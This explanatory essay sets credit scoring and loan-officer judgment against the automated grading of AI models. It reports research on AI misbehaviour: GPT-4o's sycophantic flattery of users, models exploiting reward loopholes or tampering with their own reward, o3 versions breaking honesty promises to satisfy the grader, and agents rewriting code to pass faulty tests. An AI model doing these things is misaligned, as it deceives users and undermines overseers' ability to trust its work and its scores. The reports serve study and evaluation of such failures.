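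OpenAI attributes the problem to the tasks' origin in open-source projects, where contributors and maintainers often work out what a change should do in a long discussion. Somebody then writes a test for that particular change, without trying to allow for every other correct solution. The benchmark includes the test but may leave out the discussion that explains it. Liberti and Petersen warned of the same kind of information loss in lending.

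### The GPT-4o update

The people in charge of an AI system can also receive soft information about it and still base their decision on the numbers instead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that this happened at the company in April 2025.

On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

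OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

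Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and avoiding it was part of the company's published guidelines for its models.

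Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some worried about changes in its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone, and it chose to launch.

OpenAI watched how people used the new version for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

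The testers were at a disadvantage because their worry was hard to verify. Anyone at OpenAI could look up the A/B results and read them the same way. But a colleague who had not talked to the model could not check whether it felt off, and the testers could not name a specific fault to look for. In Stein's model of the firm, managers who can prove their case win the budget for a similar reason.

OpenAI's procedures made this worse. A failed safety evaluation could block a launch, but the company had not formally made personality or tone a reason to block one. OpenAI therefore had to decide how much the testers' impressions mattered while looking at good results.

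The A/B test results were also less independent than they looked, because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had just used to train the model. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well in such a test. The testers were among the few people judging the model by another standard.

OpenAI now calls the launch "the wrong call", but whether the decision was unreasonable at the time is less clear. Testers may feel that something is slightly off before many launches that turn out fine, and OpenAI, like Lewis Tappan with his credit agency's free trial, gives no count of false alarms. OpenAI could in principle run a residual test on its testers' ratings, but it had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, far too few for the test to be reliable.

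The company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add evaluations for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and tell users more about what each update changes.

### Judges and experts on written work

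OpenAI's testers were few, and their impression was vague. Several studies have compared automated graders with experts more systematically, on writing that has no answer key.

In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 105 people with experience of writing AI papers to compare pairs of literature reviews on subjects they knew, without telling them who or what had written each draft. The human drafts ranked first overall and on all four specific qualities, which included structure and coverage. When an AI draft was compared with a human draft and there was a clear winner, the AI draft won 23 per cent of the time.

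The researchers then gave 500 of the comparisons to an LLM judge, Qwen3-235B. The table shows overall ratings for some of the ten kinds of draft. As with chess ratings, a higher number means more wins against strong opponents. The order within each column matters, but the numbers can't be compared across columns because the scales differ.

| Who or what wrote the draft | Rating from experts | Rating from the judge |
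|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The human drafts fell from first place in the experts' ranking to eighth in the judge's. Yet the judge ranked the nine AI systems in the same order as the experts did, except that two adjacent pairs were swapped. A developer who used this judge only to compare AI systems would have had no reason to distrust it.

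The experts agreed with one another 86 per cent of the time on which draft was more useful overall, so differences of taste among them can't explain the reversal. The judge agreed with them 61 per cent of the time, although each tie earned it half a mark, which pulls that figure towards 50. But the experts agreed with one another only 56 per cent of the time on the quality of the suggestions for future research, so there was little consensus for any judge to match.

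Zhao and colleagues suspect that LLM judges share a bias towards fluent, polished text. Two different judge models agreed with each other about 75 per cent of the time, even on qualities where they matched the experts poorly. When the researchers showed a judge model examples of how experts had decided similar cases, its agreement with the experts on overall usefulness rose from 0.47 to 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

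AI-written text also caused problems in a study of German law. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 15 exam-style cases. For each case, they chose one answer written by a person without AI, one by a person with AI, and one by an AI system alone. Three reviewers graded each answer without knowing its origin. The person who had written the case also graded each answer, but knew its origin. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini, applied the same rubric.

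The reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their highest and lowest marks for an answer were an average of 24 points apart on a 100-point scale. The judge's marks were an average of 11 points from the mean of the three reviewers' marks, well within the range of human disagreement. But its marks correlated less closely with the reviewers' for AI-written answers (0.64) than for human-written ones (0.76).

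A correlation can fall merely because the AI-written answers were more alike in quality, which leaves less variation to predict. Nagl and colleagues therefore also measured how far marks were from a standard, the case author's mark. They counted the judge as able to replace one of the five blind reviewers if its marks were about as close to the standard as that reviewer's, with some allowance for the judge being cheaper. The judge could replace three reviewers on human-written answers but none on AI-written answers. All five of the other judge models they tried also did worse on the AI-written answers.

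These results are tentative because they come from only 15 AI-written answers and five reviewers. One reviewer judging differently would move the result by 20 percentage points. The pattern is still worrying because developers mostly use automated graders on AI-written text, and a grader's success on human exam answers may not be much reason to trust it on AI-written ones.

Other studies found that automated judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked whether a chatbot's reply broke a particular rule. The judge agreed with human annotators 86.7 per cent of the time, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9 per cent of the time. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge agreed with an individual expert 68 per cent of the time, while two experts agreed 58 per cent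 of the time, though there were only ten pairs of reports.

These results conflict with the failures less than they first appear to. Whether a reply breaks a stated rule is fairly hard information. The research reports were all AI-written, so their judge didn't have to compare AI drafts with human ones, and the judge of literature reviews also erred mainly on such comparisons. The German study fits less neatly, since its judge struggled to mark AI-written answers even on their own.

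AI and human reviewers can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. *MathlibPR* (2026) examined 12 cases in which AI reviewers had correctly said that a change to a mathematics library was not ready to merge. In six of them, the AI reviewer's reasons were unrelated to the maintainers' documented concerns or unsupported by them, so a developer who acted on those reviews would have fixed the wrong thing.

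### Whether more graders help

When one automated grader is unreliable, taking a vote among several can cancel out individual mistakes, but only if the graders make different ones. The bidding on Prosper may have cancelled out lenders' mistakes in the same way.

Statisticians have a simple way to measure how much independent information a panel provides. Suppose that each of $n$ judges is wrong equally often and that the average correlation between any two judges' errors is $\rho$. The panel's average error rate is then as uncertain as that of a smaller panel of fully independent judges, whose size is

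$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges count as nine independent judges if their errors are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), but as only one if they always make the same mistakes ($\rho = 1$).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven model families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The right answer to each question was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Even a hundred judges with the same average correlation would be equivalent to fewer than three, because the formula levels off at 1 / 0.391.

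On the main set of questions, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. On two other sets, the best judge alone beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli calculates that if the judges had been equally accurate individually but made their errors independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time on the main set. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time.

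People make correlated errors too. Kohli puts the human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure, depending on the questions. This makes them look somewhat better than they are, because their own majority vote defined the right answer.

Choosing better models does not stop automated judges from making the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges built from small, freely available models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right more than 90 per cent of the time on the same kind of task. But all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

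Mixing strong and weak models gave more independent information, with 11 judges equivalent to 3.8 independent ones. The verdicts were not always better, since judges that make different mistakes help only if they aren't wrong too often. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models. On another, the mixed panel was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 68.0 per cent for the leading models.

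Shared errors can also make a small difference between two AI systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of answers produce 1,000 votes. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples from one set of questions. They found a statistically significant difference in 79 per cent of the samples when they counted every vote as separate evidence, and in 52 per cent when they counted each pair of answers once.

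Automated judges built on different designs can make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. In the cases where one of these models, Jev, was most confident and wrong, LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the errors had been independent. Passing Jev's uncertain cases to an LLM judge saved money, but it never improved accuracy by more than 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

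Some of these shared errors may reflect differences in how people and automated judges use a scale. On most of the panels with graded scales, Jev and the LLM judges gave lower marks than people did, perhaps because nobody had told them what the human raters meant by a 3 or a 4. The bank officers who rated honesty from 1 to 5 had the same difficulty. These differences affect a developer much as other shared errors do, because a second judge that misreads the scale in the same way will agree with the first.

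A human reviewer can be worth having even when the automated grader is more accurate. In an invented example, the grader judges 90 of 100 answers correctly. A second grader that makes the same ten mistakes finds none of them. A person who is right only 80 per cent of the time, but whose errors are unrelated to the grader's, will disagree with it on eight of the ten. The person will also disagree on 18 of the 90 answers the grader got right, so someone has to recheck 26 answers to find eight mistakes.

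## What happens when a model is trained on its grader

In the comparisons above, a grader's mistake gave one answer the wrong mark and had no further effect. In training, developers use the marks to change the model, so its later answers contain more of whatever the grader rewarded. People and models can adapt to a score in three ways, and each does a different kind of damage.

One way to raise a score is to neglect whatever it leaves out, as the New England loan officers did when their bonus depended on volume and speed. The score can still be accurate about what it measures while everything else gets worse. Another way is to alter the inputs, which makes the score itself wrong, as when a loan officer types in a higher income than the applicant earns. A model might also learn to pursue the grader's approval as a goal. As long as the grader rewards good work, this model's answers look the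 same as those of a model that does what its developers intended. The two behave differently only when the grader rewards something the developers don't want.

### Loan officers who kept trying

A bank worried about its loan officers' judgment could base loans on hard information alone. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied almost 250,000 retail loan applications to see how well this works. A computer model calculated each applicant's rating from hard information, but loan officers entered the data and had an incentive to lend as much as possible. When the rating fell short of the bank's cut-off, an officer could change the entries and run the model again.

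The working paper by Berg and colleagues reports that officers used repeated trials to move loans over the cut-off. The pattern appeared both in a comparison of applications just above and just below the cut-off and when the bank changed the cut-off. Loans with more trials were also more likely to default, which suggests that officers were making the figures look better and not just correcting typing mistakes.

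The bank had taken away the officers' discretion over the decision, but they still controlled the data. Hard information, such as a typed income, means the same thing to everyone who reads it and can be verified, but it can still be false if nobody checks it.

When an AI model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, researchers call it reward hacking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes training language models on four games with built-in loopholes. In one game the model could tamper with its own reward, and in another it graded its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

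### Why raters keep some rules secret

Liberti and Petersen note that a bank can decide in advance how it will weigh hard information. Anyone who learns the rule then knows which figure to change.

Raters therefore often publish part of a rule and keep the rest secret. Borrowers can learn that paying on time raises a FICO score, but the exact formula is private, so they can't calculate the easiest way to gain five points. AI developers hide some of a benchmark's tests for a similar reason.

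Secrecy has drawbacks for honest people. A refused applicant may not know what to improve, or whether the rating contains a mistake. Hidden requirements can also cause good work to fail, as they did in the coding benchmark that OpenAI audited.

Keeping the formula secret also works poorly against someone who can keep trying. A loan officer who reruns the bank's model learns a little about its formula each time. A language model may receive many thousands of scores during training, which the training program uses to adjust it. The model's answers can therefore move towards what a secret formula rewards, even if the model has no information about the grader.

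### How training on a grader works

Training on a grader is a form of reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a task and has it write several answers. The grader scores each one. A program then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. These steps then repeat with new tasks and the slightly changed model.

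Suppose that half of a model's answers to medical questions sound confident and half sound hesitant. The grader gives the confident answers an average of 0.8 and the hesitant ones 0.6, perhaps because the confident ones are also better organised. In a simplified version of training, each kind of answer becomes more or less common in proportion to its score. The share of confident answers then rises from 50 per cent to 57 per cent after one round, and to about 95 per cent after ten. This can happen even if the grading instructions never mention confidence.

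Biologists describe the same process in evolution with the Price equation. If each answer keeps its trait from one round to the next, the equation reduces to

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar{r}}$$

where $z$ is the trait (here 1 for a confident answer and 0 for a hesitant one), $\bar{z}$ is its average, $r$ is the score and $\bar{r}$ is the average score. The covariance, $\operatorname{Cov}(r, z)$, is positive when answers with the trait tend to score higher. In the example it is 0.05 and the average score is 0.7, which gives the first round's rise of about 7 percentage points.

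*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests the Price equation on a language model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The experiment tracked three features of the model's internal activity: one initially associated with higher reward, one with lower reward and one with neither. Only later layers were trained, so the features' average levels could change only because the model wrote different text. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which its average level moved, but the size and course of the change varied. The reward came from checkable answers, so even training with a grader that marks every answer correctly can change traits that nobody meant to change.

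### When the score rises and quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a model is trained for too long on an imperfect grader. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge every version of the model would have been expensive. The researchers trained other reward models, called proxies, to imitate the gold model's choices, then optimised a language model against these proxies. This let them compare the proxy score with the gold score, which stood for true quality.

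At first both scores rose. After a certain point the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, which researchers call overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in the gold score, $\pi$ is the model after training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models are. To calculate it, one takes answers from the trained model, divides each answer's probability after training by its probability before, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's faults reduce it later.

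With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.4 for $\beta$, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when $d$ is 4.5. By the time $d$ reaches 12.2, the model is no better than when training began. But the proxy score keeps growing roughly in proportion to $d$, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress.

A better proxy delays the fall in the gold score. The researchers varied the size of the proxy while keeping the language model at 1.2 billion parameters (its adjustable weights) and the training data at 90,000 examples. For reinforcement learning, they could describe the effect of the proxy's size by changing $\beta$ alone, which let them predict the gold score's peak. With $\beta$ at 0.3 in the invented example, the gain peaks at about 3.1.

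Overoptimization also occurs in newer methods that train a language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. The researchers also corrected for length, because graders often favour long answers, but this did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

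More human judgments help, but surprisingly slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified setting the possible gain in quality grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons between answers used to build the proxy, and $K$ is the allowed divergence from the starting model. The reasoning resembles picking the best of many random draws. Comparisons can identify good answers only among those that somebody compared, and the best of a million draws is not much better than the best of a thousand. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 41 per cent.

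Aouad and colleagues tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results. It implies that the distance a developer can safely train a model from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Training beyond that distance fits the proxy's mistakes.

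All three studies use an AI model as the standard of quality, so they measure how one automated grader differs from another. If people notice faults that both graders miss, true quality could peak earlier than the studies show. The same concern applies to LLM judges and rubrics. Training a model on scores from the judge that underrated human literature reviews would probably produce more of whatever earned the AI drafts higher scores. A rubric makes the grader's standards easier to inspect, but any quality it omits doesn't count toward the score.

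### Models that side with the grader

The curves show that quality falls, but not what the model has learned. It may have picked up habits that happen to score well, or it may have learned to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second possibility reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They tested for it by changing a model's beliefs about the grader and checking whether its behaviour changed.

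The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that its grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code and that users preferred single ones. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

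$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy chooses option $f$, such as double quotation marks. In the first term the grader, $G$, prefers $f$ and the other authority, $D$, prefers the alternative, and in the second term they swap. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The two authorities have to disagree, because a model that knows only the grader's preference may assume that users share it.

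Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each version was trained to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader on average. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents left out the grader and put users, OpenAI's leadership and European law in conflict with one another, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to documents of any kind.

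The most worrying test asked a model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it had learned about the grader. When it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version did. The documents discussed honesty at length and seem to have made both versions more honest overall, so the gap between the two conditions matters more than any single rate.

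Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results apply to coding tasks, and the strength of the trend in o3 varied between evaluations. The o3 versions were also intermediate ones without the safety training a released model would receive. It is unclear how general the effect is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it counts against assuming that every model trained this way becomes a reward-seeker.

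### Why reward-seeking might spread

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It measures the training pressures behind each change, and the researchers tested it on several models and training methods. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

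Suppose a developer trains a model on 1,000 tasks. A habit that suits only one environment can earn reward on all 1,000 if they all come from that environment, but on only ten if they are spread evenly across 100 environments. Working out what the grader rewards may still earn reward on all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier post, reaches a similar conclusion using a toy model, in which reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough.

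However, doing what the developer intended also works in many environments. If every grader rewarded exactly that, varied training would not favor reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gains its advantage where graders are flawed, because there it earns points that honest work does not. More varied training may therefore help or harm depending on how good the graders are, so it is a doubtful remedy on its own.

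### What agents do after seeing an accepted cheat

A model's behaviour can also change without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. It could submit correct code and fail, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to pass the faulty test.

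When agents using the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

To find out how much the label mattered, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When Vaid added a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Agents seem to have treated acceptance as permission, but they could also see in the record a method that passed the test, even when the cheat had been rejected.

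Some agents also cheated with no example to copy. Of 68 agents that worked alone with an empty record, and whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents that worked in teams, also with an empty record but without that sentence in their instructions, 4 cheated. This is some evidence for hiding acceptance rules from agents, although agents in ordinary use will often know that their code has to pass tests.

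In the economic theory of informational cascades, people who see earlier decisions, but not the information behind them, ignore what they know and follow the crowd. Liberti and Petersen cite such cascades as a danger of reducing soft information to a yes or no. Vaid's agents could see the code and the rule as well as the label, so missing information is unlikely to explain why they followed their teammates.

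It is less clear how long the effect lasts. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first problem had an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents working on one problem, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

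Models differed greatly too. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model tested, though, and in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would begin in ordinary use.

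### How closely AI grading resembles lending

The people in a loan have rough counterparts in AI.

| Lending | AI grading |
|---|---|
| Borrower, who may default | Model, whose work may fail |
| Loan officer, who gathers information about the borrower | Human reviewer, who examines the work |
| Credit score or rating model | Automated grader |
| Investor, who buys loans on the strength of the numbers | Manager or customer, who relies on the grade without reading the work |

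The comparison with lending is weakest for the loan officer. In the study of repeated trials, loan officers supplied the inputs to the bank's model. An AI agent often supplies the inputs to its own grader, by writing code and then the report on whether the code works, so it acts as both borrower and loan officer.

Training also acts on a model much more directly than a score acts on a borrower. A credit score gives people a reason to change, and they may respond slowly, partly or not at all, whereas training changes the model's weights to raise the score, however small the gain. A reward model fitted to an old model's answers has the same weakness as the default models fitted to earlier subprime loans. The weakness can cause problems sooner, because each round of training changes the answers the reward model scores. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal for GPT-4o helped change the model in this way.

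A bad habit can then appear in every copy of a model at once, whereas a bank's loan officers each have their own. But a developer can undo its mistake faster than a bank, which can't take back a loan it has already made. OpenAI restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day. Developers can also run experiments that a bank can't run on its loan officers. For example, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs.

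AI developers have another advantage in their records. A bank can't recover what an officer would have learned on a visit that never happened, but a reviewer can read an AI agent's transcript a year later if the developer has kept it. The transcript still doesn't include the follow-up questions a reviewer might have asked, or what happened after the user closed the chat. It also doesn't always show why a model acted as it did. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8 in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

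Banks can observe outcomes more easily than AI developers can. A missed payment appears in the accounts within months, and everyone can agree that it happened. The New England bank dropped its bonus scheme after about a year because its risk managers saw the defaults. Some AI failures are equally clear, such as a program that crashes. But a person who follows flattering advice into a bad decision may never connect the two, and readers of a research summary may never notice that it leaves out an important study. Without a recorded outcome, a developer can't run a residual test, so it may not find out that its reviewers knew something the grader's scores didn't reflect.

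## When scores do better than human judgment

A reviewer who disagrees with a score may know something useful or may be wrong. Researchers have been comparing experts with formulas since the 1920s, mostly on questions whose outcomes were later recorded, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

### Meehl and the broken leg

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men on parole from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his offence and whether he had held a job, and counted how many were favourable. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). Prison psychiatrists, who had also made predictions, were slightly better than the count at predicting success but much worse at predicting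 failure, and they left many cases undecided (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

By 1954, when he published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl had found about 20 studies comparing the two methods in his title. In clinical prediction, a specialist thinks about the facts and reaches a conclusion, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them. Statistical prediction did at least as well in all but one study, and a later correction changed that result to a tie.

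One early study made a comparison similar to that between a loan officer and a credit score. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions of first-year grades with those of an equation that used only an aptitude test and the student's high-school record. The counsellors had this information too, as well as personality tests and an eight-page form about the student's life, and they interviewed every student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

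Grove and Meehl summarise a later review of 136 studies, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64 studies, the expert was clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. Clearly better meant leading by a margin such as 60 per cent right against 50. The experts had more information than the formula in most studies, and never had less. The eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common, so Grove and Meehl could not name a field where experts do best. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of the review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, puts the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent.

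Recht argues that formulas win almost by definition when people judge predictions by their average accuracy. Let $x$ be everything on a borrower's file, and suppose that $n_x$ of $N$ borrowers have identical files and a fraction $q_x$ of those default. Anyone working only from the file should give them all the same prediction, $p(x)$. The average penalty is then

$$\sum_{x} \frac{n_x}{N}\Big[q_x\,S(p(x),1) + (1-q_x)\,S(p(x),0)\Big]$$

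where $S(p,y)$ is the penalty for predicting $p$ when the outcome is $y$ (1 for default, 0 for repayment). The best prediction for each group depends only on $q_x$, its default rate. With the penalty $(p-y)^2$, called the Brier score, the best prediction is $q_x$ itself, and the obvious way to estimate that is to count past defaults.

Suppose that 100 borrowers have identical files and 20 of them will default. A formula that gives each one a 20 per cent risk has an average penalty of 0.16. A loan officer rates half of them at 10 per cent and half at 30 per cent. If the officer's hunches are unrelated to repayment, the penalty rises to 0.17. If the hunches are right, so that 5 of the first 50 default and 15 of the second 50, it falls to 0.15. The officer can therefore beat a well-made formula only by knowing something that is not in the file. Yet in Meehl's evidence, even experts who had extra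 information, like Sarbin's counsellors, surprisingly rarely gained from it.

Meehl accepted that extra information could matter. In his best-known example, a table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays. This Friday he has a broken leg, so anyone who knows this should ignore the table.

But experts may see exceptions like the broken leg where there are none. Overruling the table turns a sure mistake into a correct prediction when the exception is real, but cuts the chance of being right from 90 per cent to 10 per cent when it is imaginary. Overruling therefore improves accuracy overall only if more than four in nine of the exceptions are real. Meehl's solution was to record how often an expert is right when he insists that a case is different. As he put it, "we can check up on him actuarially". The residual test applies much the same idea to loan officers.

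Formulas can also use soft information, if somebody records it. In 1941 Phyllis Wittman built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of its 30 items were psychiatrists' impressions, some very speculative. The scale correctly identified 90 per cent of the patients who recovered fully, compared with 52 per cent for the psychiatric staff's own predictions. Grove and Meehl stress that what kind of information is used and how it is combined are separate questions. A bank could still send officers to visit borrowers and use a formula to weigh what they report.

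### Two experiments with car loans

In June 2001, an American company that sold and financed used cars for people with poor credit introduced credit scoring. Before that, salespeople asked buyers about their income, work and family, often without recording the answers. Every buyer had to put down at least $600. Afterwards, a computer used credit-bureau records to set the minimum deposit, which rose to as much as $1,500 for the riskiest buyers. Safer buyers could borrow more and get better cars.

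*The Impact of Information Technology on Consumer Lending* (Einav, Jenkins and Levin, 2009) compared a car lender's loans in 2000 with those in the year after it adopted credit scoring, and found that profits rose by about $1,000 per loan, on loans that averaged about $9,000. Fewer high-risk applicants bought a car, and those who did defaulted less often. Low-risk buyers defaulted about as often as before but took larger loans, which were profitable at interest rates near 30 per cent. The changes in high-risk and low-risk lending raised profits by similar amounts.

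The economy also changed between the two periods, but adjusting for local unemployment and house prices made little difference, and profits rose at every dealership. A bigger limitation is that the company had not previously used credit-bureau records. The $1,000 therefore includes the value of this new hard information and does not show how well salespeople would have done with the same records.

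Default rates had differed greatly across the dealerships. If this was because some managers were better judges of buyers, using the same score everywhere should have narrowed the gaps. The 2009 draft found little sign of this, but the published version, *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending* (2013), reports that profits became more alike across dealerships. This suggests that the score partly made up for poor local judgment.

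A larger lender, which buys car loans from more than 4,000 dealerships, ran a cleaner test. From 2013, it randomly sent about half of its applications to a computer and the rest to human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) found that the computer's loans earned 10.2 per cent more profit (2.7 percentage points) and had a default rate 6.8 per cent lower (1.6 percentage points). The computer also charged interest rates about 0.44 percentage points higher, so some of the extra profit probably came from pricing.

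Human underwriters and the computer did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. The underwriters did worse than the computer on loans that were riskier or harder to predict, where one might expect experience to help most.

Incentives seem to explain part of this. The lender required special approval and a higher interest rate when a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125 per cent of the car's value. Human underwriters approved a suspicious number of risky loans just below that limit, where they could offer a lower rate and were more likely to win the customer from other lenders. Jansen and colleagues found that, three years later, loans just below the limit had a default rate 8 percentage points lower if the computer had approved them than if a person had. In a discussion of the study, *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) notes that underwriters earned about $41 per contract, plus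 quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. She asks whether complicated loans were harder for people to judge or just easier to manipulate.

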